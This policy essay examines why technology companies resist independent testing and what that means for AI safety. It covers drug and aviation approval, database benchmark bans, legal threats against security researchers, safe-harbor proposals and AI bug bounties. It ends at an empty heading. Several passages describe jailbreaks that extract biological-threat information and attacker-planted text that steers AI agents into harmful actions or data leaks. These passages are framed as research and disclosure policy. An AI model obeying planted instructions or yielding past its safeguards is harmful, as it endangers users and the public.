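# Why technology companies resist outside checks on their products, and what this does to AI safety

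## What an outside check is, and why most software is sold without one

An outside check is any test, review, inspection or investigation of a company or its product by people the company does not employ or control. American law requires one before a new drug, an airliner or a child's toy can be sold. It does not require one for most software, including the large AI models that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others now offer to the public. Whether it should is one of the main disputes in AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Both sides draw their arguments from the record of older industries, which have settled terms for these checks.

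### Who checks, and how

Standards specialists sort checks by who carries them out. In *Learn the Basics*, a short primer, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls the manufacturer or supplier the first party and the purchaser or user the second party. A third party is an independent body, such as a laboratory, with no interest in the deal between them. Government is treated separately because it regulates. A bakery that weighs its own loaves performs a first-party check. A supermarket that weighs a sample on delivery performs a second-party check, which is already an outside check because the baker has no control over it.

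Outside checks take several forms, which people often confuse. Testing means measuring a characteristic of something by a set procedure. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) uses the blood test as its example in *Conformity assessment*. Inspection means examining a particular object or installation and judging whether it meets requirements, as when a technician checks the fire extinguishers in an office. Carnahan and Phelps (2018), in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, caution that inspectors often rely on professional judgment, and that their findings generally cover only the items they examined or the batch those items came from.

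An audit is a third-party assessment of whether a company's claims are true or its practices meet a stated standard. For example, an accountant might go through a charity's receipts and bank statements to see whether its published accounts are right. Certification, such as the Energy Star label on a refrigerator, is a third party's written statement that something meets specified requirements. When the maker issues the statement itself, it is called a supplier's declaration of conformity.

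After an accident causes harm, investigators work out what went wrong. In American civil aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board does this job. It issues recommendations but has no power to regulate or fine anyone.

Carnahan and Phelps strictly separate testing from attestation. A laboratory provides data, and someone else has to decide whether the data are good enough. So when an AI company announces that an outside group tested its new model, the announcement can be accurate even if the group never concluded that the model was safe.

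### Four questions to ask of any check

Two checks with the same name can differ enormously in value. Most of the difference depends on who chooses and pays the checker, what the checker may see, who controls publication, and what happens after a bad result.

A company undergoing an outside check often both chooses the checker and pays for the check, but it can do one without the other. In a client-pays audit, which is how large American companies get their accounts audited, the company picks the auditor and pays the bill. A drug company also pays for its review, through fees that Congress authorized, but it cannot switch to another regulator if it dislikes the one it has.

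Outside checkers differ in what they are allowed to see. A restaurant critic tastes only what the kitchen sends out, while a health inspector can open the refrigerator.

Companies often control what an outsider publishes through a redaction right, a contractual right to remove specified kinds of information from the outsider's report before it appears. Some redaction is reasonable, since a public report shouldn't explain how to get past a model's safeguards against helping with biological weapons. But readers cannot tell whether a blacked-out passage hid dangerous information, a trade secret or an embarrassment. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that auditors give a full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while everyone else gets a summary or a redacted version.

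The law may set the consequences of a bad result from an outside check, or there may be none. The Consumer Product Safety Commission requires independent testing of children's products and backs the rule with civil and criminal penalties, market surveillance and a recall system. But when a software firm hires a consultant and she finds a flaw, the firm decides what to do about it.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found that taking part in an AI test is weak evidence of having control over it. In a joint exercise in 2025, led by Singapore and the United Kingdom, Kenya's AI Safety Institute built test tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and translated and annotated test data in Kiswahili. The published record does not show Kenyan staff running the models. The paper also examined twelve African evaluation projects. Evaluators who designed the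 tests but did not control the computing power, funding and model access were at most partly independent. The sample is small, the evidence comes from documents, and Adan and colleagues acknowledge that it does not settle whether Kenya could have repeated the exercise alone. Still, a list of participating institutions is little help in judging which of them could have continued if the company or the lead institute had objected.

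### What has to happen before sale

A company with a new drug first tests it on people in three phases of clinical trials, with more subjects in each phase. It then applies to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for approval. According to the FDA's *Step 4*, a public guide to drug review, the application must include reports on all studies, data and analyses. Reviewers can refuse to accept an incomplete application, and they have 6 to 10 months to review a complete one. A medical officer and a statistician review the clinical data, a pharmacologist reviews the animal studies, and a supervisor in each discipline checks their work. Meanwhile, inspectors visit trial sites to look for signs that someone fabricated, manipulated or withheld data. A senior official then decides whether to approve the drug. According to the Congressional Research Service's *How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates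 Their Safety and Effectiveness*, the reviewers consider the drug's label and manufacturing methods as well as its safety and effectiveness.

The company runs the trials, and the FDA does not normally repeat them. So even the strictest regime in common use relies largely on companies testing their own products. It is still an outside check because the agency sees the underlying evidence and can refuse approval.

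The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies an airliner's design, then the manufacturer's production system, and then each aircraft before it may carry passengers. Approval involves simulations and flight tests with human pilots. Here too the manufacturer does most of the testing. It also does much of the certifying, because the FAA authorizes some of the company's employees to act on the agency's behalf. Brundage and colleagues, drawing on a 2020 report by a House of Representatives committee, write that Boeing self-certified 96% of the parts of its 737 MAX. Two of those aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and in 2020 Congress limited self-certification of safety-critical systems. An airliner always has to pass an outside check, but how much of that check outsiders perform has varied a great deal.

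A company can sell a word processor or an accounting package without any agency's permission. Laws against fraud and deceptive advertising apply only after the fact. Outside checks do happen, though. Business customers ask for audits of security practices, Apple reviews apps before listing them in its store, and many firms hire penetration testers, who attack a system with the owner's consent to find its weaknesses. Brundage and colleagues describe conventional security auditing as mature and widely adopted. But it comes from contracts and commercial custom, so a seller whose customers don't ask for it can usually do without it.

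| | New drug | Airliner | Ordinary software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses and pays the checker | The FDA assigns its own staff; the company pays fees under federal law | The FAA is in charge but delegates work to the manufacturer's employees | The maker or a customer, if either wants a check |
| What the checker may see | All studies and data, plus trial sites | Design data, test results, the factory and the aircraft | Whatever the maker agrees to show |
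| Who controls publication | The FDA, which publishes reviews of drugs it approves | The FAA, which publishes the certified design's basic data and limits; much of the rest stays confidential | Usually whoever commissioned the check |
| What follows from a bad result | No approval, so no sale | No certificate, so no passengers | The maker decides whether to fix, delay or sell |

### Why software escaped

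Congress never required software to be approved before sale, and no single law exempted it, so some of the reasons have to be inferred. Carnahan and Phelps offer useful criteria. They write that a maker's own declaration is generally used when the consequences of a faulty product are minor, when there are suitable penalties for selling one, or when there is a way to remove it from the market, and sometimes more than one of these conditions holds.

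For decades the consequences of software failure looked low. When a program crashed, someone lost an afternoon's work. Drug laws, by contrast, were tightened after disasters far worse than anything a spreadsheet had caused. In 1937 a medicine called sulfanilamide killed over 100 people, and the following year the law began to require evidence of safety before a drug went on sale. After the thalidomide tragedy of 1957 to 1961, the law also required proof that a drug works. Aviation followed a different path. Industry leaders championed the Air Commerce Act of 1926 because they believed the airplane would not reach its commercial potential without federal safety standards. Software makers did not need such standards to find customers, since people bought their products despite the bugs.

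Software is also cheap to correct. A drug company that discovers a fault has to retrieve tablets from pharmacies, while a software company can send a patch over the internet at almost no cost per copy, so it makes commercial sense to release early and fix the faults customers find. But updates can spread faults as quickly as fixes. In July 2024, a defective update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate, and technicians had to fix many of them by hand.

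Software falls short of this standard on penalties. Licenses commonly offer a program "as is," disclaim implied warranties and cap damages at the price of the license. American courts have often upheld such terms. In *M.A. Mortenson Co. v. Timberline Software* (2000), a construction contractor blamed a bug in its bidding software for a bid that was $1.95 million too low. The Washington Supreme Court enforced a license that limited recovery to the fee the contractor had paid. Courts are less willing to enforce these clauses when a consumer is physically injured, and the clauses do not automatically bind bystanders. But the customer usually bears ordinary financial losses. In many trades, the fear of lawsuits partly makes up for a lack of inspection, but software companies have had rather little of either.

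Some software does get an outside check when a fault could kill someone directly. The standard cautionary case is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose software faults contributed to massive overdoses of six patients between 1985 and 1987. The FDA reviews the software in devices such as pacemakers and infusion pumps, along with some programs that are medical devices in their own right, although many low-risk devices need no review before sale. The FAA examines flight software as part of the aircraft, and the industry standard it accepts, DO-178C, requires more evidence when a failure would have worse effects. Code can therefore be reviewed in advance, but this is easier in these fields because the reviewer knows what the software is for and which version will be in use.

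### AI models and the people who test them

Frontier developers are the companies that train AI models among the most capable in existence, and they include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The organizations that test their models or examine their safety practices go by the name of evaluators. Among private ones, METR is known for measuring how long a task a model can complete on its own, Apollo Research for studying deceptive behavior, SecureBio for biological risks and Irregular for cybersecurity. The main government bodies are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST; both started out as "AI Safety Institutes" and took their present names in 2025. They belong to an international network of ten members. The whole field is tiny: Brundage and colleagues put dedicated safety evaluation capacity at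 probably a few hundred full-time employees. (Several of them work for METR, Apollo Research and similar groups, so they have an interest in the growth they recommend.)

The old reasons for selling software without an outside check apply only partly to AI models. Developers now test whether their models can help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, so the possible harms are hard to call minor. A company can change a model on its own servers overnight, but it cannot recall one once other people have copies of its weights, the numbers that training produces. Models that are easy to change are also harder to check, because an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks.

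How much an evaluator can find out depends heavily on access. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs. Gray-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as its chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it generates before an answer. White-box access includes the weights, the architecture and the full internal activity. Brundage and colleagues use "outside-the-box" for access to material beyond the model itself, such as training data, source code, internal documents and "helpful-only" versions with few safety restrictions.

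If a tester with black-box access asks for help making a pathogen and the model refuses, she learns that the safeguard held against that wording, but not whether the model could have helped. To find that out, she would need a helpful-only version of the model, which is built not to refuse. In January 2026 most evaluators had only the access of an ordinary customer, and their tests rarely lasted more than a few weeks.

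Developers mostly decide these matters themselves. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the developers' industry body, describes companies bringing in assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals." Outsiders may confirm the developer's evaluations, test its safety claims by other methods, or supply expertise and staff that the company lacks, though supplying expertise and staff is closer to contract work than to a check. The Forum also suggests that for models far from dangerous capability thresholds, targeted confirmation of the developer's work may be sufficient. That is a reasonable way to ration scarce evaluators, but the developer normally measures how far a model is from the threshold. Current proposals would take some of these decisions away from companies. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), a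 survey by the advocacy group Center for Democracy and Technology, describes proposals ranging from audits of particular uses to government approval before release.

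## How technology companies have kept testers out, and how security researchers gained entry

Companies find it harder to keep out testers they never invited, because anyone can buy a program or open an account on a website and start looking for faults. Technology companies have used license terms, legal threats and account closures to stop people from testing products or publishing what they find. Security researchers, who look for flaws that would let an intruder into a system, faced this resistance in the 1990s and 2000s, but many companies now pay them for the same work. People who study other kinds of flaws in AI models have gained much less acceptance.

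### License terms that forbid publishing results

In the early 1980s David DeWitt, an assistant professor at the University of Wisconsin, and his colleagues Dina Bitton and Carolyn Turbyfill ran the same tests on several database programs and published the results. Oracle's program was very slow. *DB Test Pioneer Makes History* (Dyck, 2002) reports DeWitt's recollection that Oracle's chief executive, Larry Ellison, phoned the department chair and demanded that he fire DeWitt. The university refused. This account relies on DeWitt's memory of a call some twenty years earlier, but the license term that followed is easy to document.

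Oracle began to prohibit its customers from publishing benchmarks, which are standard performance tests. According to Databricks' *Eliminating the DeWitt Clause for Database Benchmarking* (2021), most database vendors eventually adopted the same restriction, now known as the DeWitt clause. Moran's *The Devil's in the DeWitt Clause* (2003) named Microsoft, Oracle and Sybase among the companies using it. Ozar, in *The DeWitt Clause*, found that Microsoft's license for SQL Server requires customers to get the company's written approval before showing anyone else the results. IBM had no such clause when Dyck wrote.

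Under a DeWitt clause, a customer can test a product but can't share the results with other customers, so each of them has to repeat the tests or trust the vendor. To publish comparisons, researchers often replace a product's name with a label such as "DBMS-X," which makes the paper nearly useless to buyers.

Vendors have a fair complaint about bad benchmarks. In *Transparency in benchmarking*, an article for the database company PlanetScale, Dicken points out that results depend on data size, workload, configuration and much else. A competitor can easily design a test that its own product will win. But a vendor can answer a misleading benchmark by publishing a better one, whereas a DeWitt clause lets it suppress accurate results too. Databricks dropped its clause in 2021 and PlanetScale has also dropped its own, though Dicken writes that many cloud vendors still restrict comparisons.

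Courts have seldom ruled on these terms. In 2003 a New York court stopped the antivirus maker Network Associates from using a clause that forbade benchmarks and reviews. The judge objected mainly to wording that made the company's own rule look like a legal requirement, so a more carefully worded clause might still have been allowed.

### Threats under anti-hacking and copyright law

Two federal laws gave companies a stronger deterrent than a contract. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA) prohibits accessing a computer without authorization or beyond what was authorized. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA) prohibits getting around technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. Both laws allow private lawsuits as well as criminal charges. Security testing often involves doing something the owner did not intend, so a researcher can have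 trouble telling whether she is breaking either law.

In July 2002 a Hewlett-Packard vice president wrote to SnoSoft, a small group of researchers, after someone connected with the group published code that exploited a flaw in the company's Tru64 operating system. He warned that they could face fines of up to $500,000 and five years in prison under the DMCA. Hewlett-Packard backed down within days, after reporters wrote about the letter.

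The best-known case under the CFAA involved a transit agency rather than a technology company. In August 2008, three MIT students planned to give a conference talk about weaknesses in the fare cards of Boston's subway. The agency sued, and the day before the talk a federal judge barred them from giving it. Ten days later another judge let the order lapse, doubting that the law covered a speech to an audience, but by then the conference was over. The students had free lawyers from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, while many researchers who receive legal threats do not.

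The law has since become less threatening. In 2015 the Librarian of Congress, who can grant exemptions from section 1201, approved one for good-faith security research on several kinds of device. In 2021 the Supreme Court narrowed the CFAA in *Van Buren v. United States*, holding that people don't violate it merely by misusing information they are entitled to see.

Neither change settled the position of people who test AI models. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) note that when the New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI sought a dismissal by alleging that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. The paper also mentions a petition for a DMCA exemption covering research on bias in generative AI. The Librarian of Congress rejected it in October 2024, after the Copyright Office concluded that the researchers'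 difficulties came largely from companies' control over accounts, which an exemption would not change.

### Closed accounts, lost data and lawsuits

A company can shut researchers out without going to court by closing their accounts. In 2020 researchers at New York University released Ad Observer, a browser extension for volunteers who agreed to share the political ads that Facebook showed them. The team put the ads in a public database, the Ad Observatory, where reporters could see how campaigns were targeting voters. Facebook's own archive of political ads left out much of the targeting information. In October 2020 Facebook demanded that the project stop, and in August 2021 it disabled the researchers' accounts. This also cut off other researchers and journalists who relied on the team's access.

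Facebook said it was protecting users' privacy. It had reason to be careful, because an academic's app had earlier collected data on as many as 87 million people, and the data ended up with the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Facebook also cited its 2019 privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission. But two days after Facebook closed the accounts, an official at the commission wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the settlement did not prevent the company from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest.

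Researchers lost a more widely used tool three years later. CrowdTangle, which Facebook bought in 2016, showed journalists and academics which public posts were spreading fastest. The lists they compiled from it often embarrassed the company. Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, shut CrowdTangle down on August 14, 2024, less than three months before the US presidential election. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, contains some data that CrowdTangle lacked, but researchers have to apply for access, and commercial news organizations generally do not qualify.

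X, formerly Twitter, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in July 2023, after the nonprofit published research criticizing the platform for leaving up hateful and false posts. X accused the group of running a "scare campaign" to drive away advertisers, Kolodny reported in *Lawsuit filed by Elon Musk’s X against non-profit CCDH thrown out*. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Federal Judge Dismisses Elon Musk’s X Corp.’s Lawsuit Against Nonprofit Researchers*, X claimed that the group broke its terms of service by using software to collect posts. X did not sue for defamation, which would have put the truth of the research at issue. A federal judge in California dismissed the case on March 25, 2024, writing that it was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech." X appealed to the Ninth Circuit.

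A company can lose such a case and still make criticism expensive. X also sued Media Matters in more than one country after the group reported on advertisements appearing beside extremist posts. In May 2024 Media Matters laid off about a dozen employees, and its president cited the legal assault on the group. In December 2025 the appeals court lifted an order blocking X's Irish lawsuit, because Media Matters had waited too long to try to bring the dispute to California (Varona, 2025, *X Can Still Sue Media Matters In Ireland, 9th Circ. Rules*). The ruling did not address whether the group's article was accurate.

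The European Union has taken part of the decision about access away from the platforms. Under its Digital Services Act, qualifying researchers, including some at nonprofits, can request data that is already public from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Since October 29, 2025, researchers can also apply to a national regulator for internal data if they are studying risks to society such as illegal content or threats to elections. The regulator vets them and orders the platform to provide the data. The platform can ask for changes only on the grounds that it does not have the data or that releasing it would seriously endanger security or confidential information.

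In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too hard for researchers to get public data. That December it fined X €120 million for three violations, including obstructing researchers. The law has given researchers a regulator to complain to, but not yet dependable access. It also applies to platforms and search engines rather than to AI models themselves.

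### How security researchers won

In the 1990s software companies often ignored private reports of security flaws or dismissed them as theoretical. Some researchers responded by publishing everything they found, often on Bugtraq, a mailing list started in 1993. They argued that customers had a right to know and that companies repaired flaws only when embarrassed. Companies replied that publication also helped attackers. In October 2001 Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response center, called the practice "information anarchy." Computer worms had spread that year through flaws that were already public, and Culp blamed researchers for publishing code that showed attackers how to exploit such flaws.

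Both arguments turned out to have some evidence behind them. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Ashish Arora, Ramayya Krishnan, Rahul Telang and Yubao Yang (2010) studied how long vendors took to release a patch and whether the flaw had become public by then. They used records from the website SecurityFocus and from the CERT Coordination Center, which relays reports of flaws to vendors. If a flaw had not yet been patched, disclosure raised the probability of a release at any given moment by nearly two and a half times. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster. Flaws were not made public at random, so the disclosed and undisclosed ones may have differed in ways the researchers could not measure, but a second set of data gave consistent results.

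Faster repairs don't necessarily mean fewer attacks. In a 2006 study, Arora, Anand Nandkumar and Telang counted attacks on decoy computers. When a vendor released a patch for a previously secret flaw, attacks rose sharply before declining. A patch shows attackers where the flaw was, and many customers are slow to install it.

Deadlines became the usual compromise. The researcher tells the company first and publishes after a fixed time, whether or not the company has acted. CERT adopted a 45-day deadline in 2000. Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for flaws in Google's and other companies' products, began allowing 90 days in 2014. In January 2015 it published a flaw in Windows two days before Microsoft planned to release the patch, although Microsoft had asked it to wait. Google later added a grace period of up to 14 days for companies with a patch nearly ready. By Project Zero's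 count, vendors took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws it reported in 2021, compared with about 80 days three years earlier. There was no comparison group, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the deadline.

Some companies remained hostile long after that. In August 2015 Mary Ann Davidson, Oracle's chief security officer, published a blog post telling customers to stop looking for flaws in Oracle's code. Some customers and their consultants were reverse-engineering it (working backward from a finished program to see how it operates), which Oracle's license prohibited. She complained about false alarms and wrote that Oracle's staff found 87% of its security flaws, while outside researchers found about 3% and customers found the rest. Even by her figures, Oracle's staff had missed about one flaw in eight. Oracle took the post down within a day, and another executive said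 it did not reflect the company's beliefs.

By then many of Oracle's peers were paying for such reports. A bug bounty is a reward for someone who finds a flaw and reports it under the company's rules. Netscape offered one in 1995, but the idea spread slowly. Google has run its program for web services continuously since November 2010. Microsoft, which had long refused to pay, started in 2013, and the US Defense Department held its first bounty in 2016. Longpre (2025) said in *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, a talk on testing AI systems, that Google paid researchers $12 million in a single year. SecurityWeek reported that Google paid them $17 million in 2025.

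Many of these programs include a safe harbor, a promise not to punish researchers who test in good faith and follow stated rules. The Justice Department made a similar promise in May 2022, when it told federal prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. The policy defines this as testing, investigating or correcting a security flaw in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the results mainly to improve security or safety. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* calls the change a hard-fought victory after years of advocacy. But the policy does not bind state prosecutors or stop companies from suing.

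Many things changed at once, so it is hard to say how much each contributed to companies' change of mind, but the order of events offers some evidence. Researchers were publishing flaws long before the Justice Department protected them. They had the software on their own machines, so companies could threaten them but could not take away their means of testing. Companies that couldn't keep flaws secret could still try to learn about them before everyone else did, and bounties were a cheap way to do so.

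Attackers and brokers made this more urgent. The worms of 2001 disrupted Microsoft's customers badly enough that in January 2002 Bill Gates told employees to put security ahead of new features. Brokers had also begun to buy flaws from researchers, passing some on to the vendor and selling others to governments that wanted to use them. Companies that only thanked researchers now had to compete with buyers who paid them. Legal protection probably helped bounties spread, but most of it arrived after the leading companies had changed their approach.

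### What AI testers asked for

Most AI researchers need an account to test a model such as ChatGPT, because it runs on the developer's servers. Unlike posts on a social network, the results are invisible to other people unless the researcher shares them. Longpre and colleagues observed in March 2024 that these features give AI developers more control over outsiders than earlier technology companies had. They found that much independent testing focused on OpenAI's widely used models and on Meta's Llama. Anyone could download Llama's weights and test it without risking an account, though its license still imposed conditions.

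"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" reviewed the policies of seven developers: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Inflection, Midjourney and Cohere. The terms of service for popular systems generally prohibited jailbreaking, which means getting a model to produce material that its safeguards are meant to block. Safety researchers have to do this to find out whether the safeguards work, though a criminal might do it to obtain the material. A company could close a researcher's account without explanation or, in principle, sue her. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification when they enforced their rules, and the review found evidence of an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney.

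Longpre and colleagues knew of accounts suspended during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers, so readers cannot check those cases. The one public case is that of Reid Southen, an artist and co-author of the paper, who showed with Gary Marcus that Midjourney's image generator could produce close copies of existing works. Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or refund, which soon cost him hundreds of dollars. The company also changed its terms to warn users that if their knowing infringement cost it money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You." Meta's license for Llama 2 withdrew the model from anyone who used the model's outputs in intellectual property litigation.

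The paper also describes subtler effects reported by its authors and their colleagues. Some researchers waited to see whether a company punished others before starting their own work. Some chose mild tests over important ones, for example by testing text when images were more likely to cause trouble. Others shared findings only with friends because they did not know whether they could publish. Several believed that knowing someone at OpenAI improved the odds of getting into its research access program. These observations come from informal conversations among people already doing such work. The paper acknowledges that this excludes anyone who gave up or never started, so the sample may well understate how many people the rules deterred.

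Their proposal has two parts, a legal safe harbor and a technical one. Under the legal safe harbor, a company would promise not to sue researchers who follow its disclosure rules, and would waive the terms of service that forbid their tests. Researchers would have to report flaws promptly, respect users' privacy and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. A company can also end a project without suing, by closing a researcher's account. Under the technical safe harbor, it would try not to suspend researchers' accounts, would offer an appeal when it did, and would restore any account it had closed wrongly.

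Longpre and colleagues answer the objection that criminals would claim to be researchers by making the protection depend on conduct. Someone who broke the disclosure rules or the law would lose it, and would have to justify her actions in court if the company sued. This answer works better for some flaws than for others. Someone who gets a model to explain how to make a pathogen has the instructions whether or not a court later decides that she acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues also concede that a company can't easily tell researchers from attackers during testing. They suggest letting universities or nonprofits vouch for researchers and take responsibility for their access, as the University of Michigan does for some of Meta's social media data, though they recognize that a company could undermine this by choosing only a few partners.

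A company's promise also can't protect researchers from prosecution. In some places it is a crime to generate certain images deliberately, whatever the purpose. Longpre and colleagues recommend that governments address such cases.

OpenAI responded to an early draft of the paper by extending its safe harbor to "academic model safety research," though the authors found the scope unclear. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the idea. Three of the authors then took the case to policymakers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024), arguing that companies were discouraging safety research by implicitly threatening bans. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* reported in February 2025 that there was still no major developer offering comprehensive protection, even though many had pledged at the White House in July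 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report problems. The brief shares some authors with the earlier work and relies on the same review of seven companies, so it isn't independent confirmation.

Even a researcher with no fear of reprisal may not know whom to tell about a flaw. In his April 2025 talk, Longpre said that people who find a flaw in an AI model tend to keep quiet, email a single company or post it on social media before someone else does. One jailbreak may work on models from Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so a report to only one of them leaves the others exposed. Longpre and a group of experts from academia, industry and civil society proposed a standard report form and a system for sending each report to everyone who needs it, though the system was still a plan when he spoke. He also argued that outsiders could test things that company staff cannot. He estimated that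 AI systems had about a billion users, writing in dozens of languages, and doubted that the internal teams had fluent speakers of each.

### Which flaws AI companies now protect

By 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all had bounties for conventional security flaws, such as a bug that exposes another customer's data, and had begun to reward some flaws specific to AI. OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty in March that covers agents, AI systems that take actions such as browsing websites or sending messages. A researcher can qualify by showing that text planted by an attacker makes a user's agent do something harmful or leak private information. The attack has to work at least half the time. SecurityWeek put the maximum reward at $7,500. Google pays up to $20,000 for attacks on its main AI products that alter a victim's account or data, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up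 to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*.

All three companies exclude ordinary jailbreaks from their public bounties. Google explained why in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, its review of the first year of rewards for flaws in generative AI. A jailbreak usually affects only the session of the person who performs it. The number of possible jailbreaks may be unlimited, and it is hard to decide whether two are the same, which matters when only the first person to report one gets paid. Models also vary in their answers, so staff may be unable to reproduce a genuine problem that occurs once in a hundred attempts. Google received over 140 reports that year. About one in six led to a change in a product, similar to the rate for its bounties in general.

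These are good reasons not to pay for every jailbreak, but much weaker reasons to withhold a safe harbor. A company can promise not to sue someone or close her account without deciding whether her discovery is new or what it is worth.

OpenAI and Anthropic pay for some jailbreaks through private programs. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of questions, if it extracts detailed answers about biological threats. In July OpenAI (2026) raised the reward in its biology program to $50,000. Both companies select participants from applicants and require them to sign non-disclosure agreements. OpenAI also has a network of outside testers whom it chooses and assigns, some for as little as five to ten hours a year, according to CyberScoop.

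Secrecy is easy to defend while a method for extracting weapons information still works, but Anthropic's terms require participants to get its consent even to disclose jailbreaks it has already fixed. Anthropic also forbids them to reveal details of the safeguards or information about the models they tested. An outsider may therefore find an important weakness, see it fixed and never be able to tell anyone how serious it was. Google asks people who report bugs to its bounty program to give reasonable notice before publishing, but says that "we buy bugs, not silence." That policy does not, however, make jailbreaks eligible for a reward.

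HackerOne, which runs bounty programs for other firms, tried to fill the legal gap in January 2026 with a standard text that companies can adopt. The *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* defines good-faith AI research to include work on an "unintended outcome" as well as a security flaw, which is broad enough to cover many jailbreaks. A company that adopts it promises not to sue over such research or report the researcher, and to waive, on a limited basis, terms of service that would interfere. The text does not explicitly promise to restore a suspended account. In its launch announcement, HackerOne (2026) mentioned Anthropic as a customer but did not name any AI developer that had adopted the safe harbor.

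Adoption would matter because existing protection for model testing is still limited. HackerOne's chief legal officer told CyberScoop that the Justice Department's 2022 policy does not necessarily cover all AI research. In March 2024, Meta's safe harbor covered only security research, and Meta alone decided who had acted in good faith. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025), Anthropic promises not to sue over good-faith research on technical flaws such as misconfigured servers, but the policy excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models." Anthropic invites people to email reports of jailbreaks, but its promise not to sue does not clearly extend to those reports.

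The public bounty policy that Anthropic posted in May 2026 also puts jailbreaks out of scope. Anthropic asks researchers who find other flaws not to publish without its written permission. It sets no deadline of its own for responding, though it refers researchers to HackerOne's disclosure guidelines. The safe harbor covers only people who, in Anthropic's "sole determination," have acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues had identified this discretion in 2024 as the most important thing to change.

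## What a company gains and loses by refusing

A company deciding whether to allow an outside check has to weigh the drawbacks of the check against how customers will interpret a refusal. Economists have studied a simplified version of this decision since the early 1980s. In their models, a seller knows how good its product is and chooses whether to tell buyers. The first models implied that a seller never gains by refusing. Later ones showed how a seller with something to hide can refuse without being penalized by buyers.

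### Why silence ought to look bad

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a hypothetical seller of boxed apples. A box holds up to 100 apples, and buyers know the seller has counted them. The seller can't lie about the number but can leave it vague. If the label promises "at least six," buyers conclude there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said so and charged more. If there is no label, they conclude the box is empty. The seller therefore does best to state the exact number.

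Paul Milgrom published a similar argument the same year. Economists call the result unraveling. The best companies disclose first, which lowers the average quality of those still silent, so the best of the remainder disclose too, and so on down to the worst.

On this reasoning, a law against lying would make mandatory disclosure unnecessary. Customers would conclude that an AI developer that turned evaluators away had a model about as bad as a model can be. They evidently don't, and several of Grossman's assumptions fail for AI. One is that buyers can verify a seller's statements at almost no cost. They can verify a diamond's weight that way, but not a doctor's claim to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world", and a developer's claim that its model is safe is much closer to the doctor's.

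Grossman also considered products like cars, whose quality is hard to describe but whose breakdowns are easy to see. For these products, a full warranty can take the place of disclosure, and buyers should suspect the quality of a product sold with less. Yet software has been sold "as is" for decades. Either buyers did not infer poor quality from this, or no seller offered them anything better.

His buyers also suffer the consequences of bad quality themselves. If an AI model helps a criminal break into a company that never used it, the model's ordinary customers may lose nothing. Even well-informed customers would then have little reason to pay less for a dangerous model.

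### When disclosure costs something

Boyan Jovanovic and Robert Verrecchia separately showed in the early 1980s that a cost of disclosure can stop the unraveling. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and buyers pay a dollar for each point of quality they expect. Disclosing costs a company $10, either to pay for the test or because competitors learn secrets from it.

A company whose quality is exactly at the cutoff, T, must do equally well whether it discloses or stays silent. If it discloses, it receives T and spends $10. If it stays silent, it receives the average quality of the silent companies, which is T/2 because their qualities are spread evenly between 0 and T.

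T − 10 = T/2, so T = 20

Companies with a quality below 20 stay silent and sell for $10. A company with a quality of 15 would net only $5 by disclosing, because disclosure costs $10. In this example the cutoff is always twice the cost of disclosure, and once that cost reaches $50 nobody discloses.

Disclosure does not raise the average price, because buyers pay what products are worth on average whether or not they can tell them apart. Smith therefore concludes in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford lecture slides, that a company would prefer to commit in advance never to disclose. In the example, the average price is $50 with or without disclosure, but four in five companies spend $10 on disclosure, which leaves the average company with $42. Each good company pays to avoid being mistaken for a bad one, though companies as a group would earn more if none did. Companies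 get much the same benefit, without any agreement, in an industry where nobody expects outside checks. The public may still lose when companies do not disclose, because other people can use the information.

### Hiding among the untested

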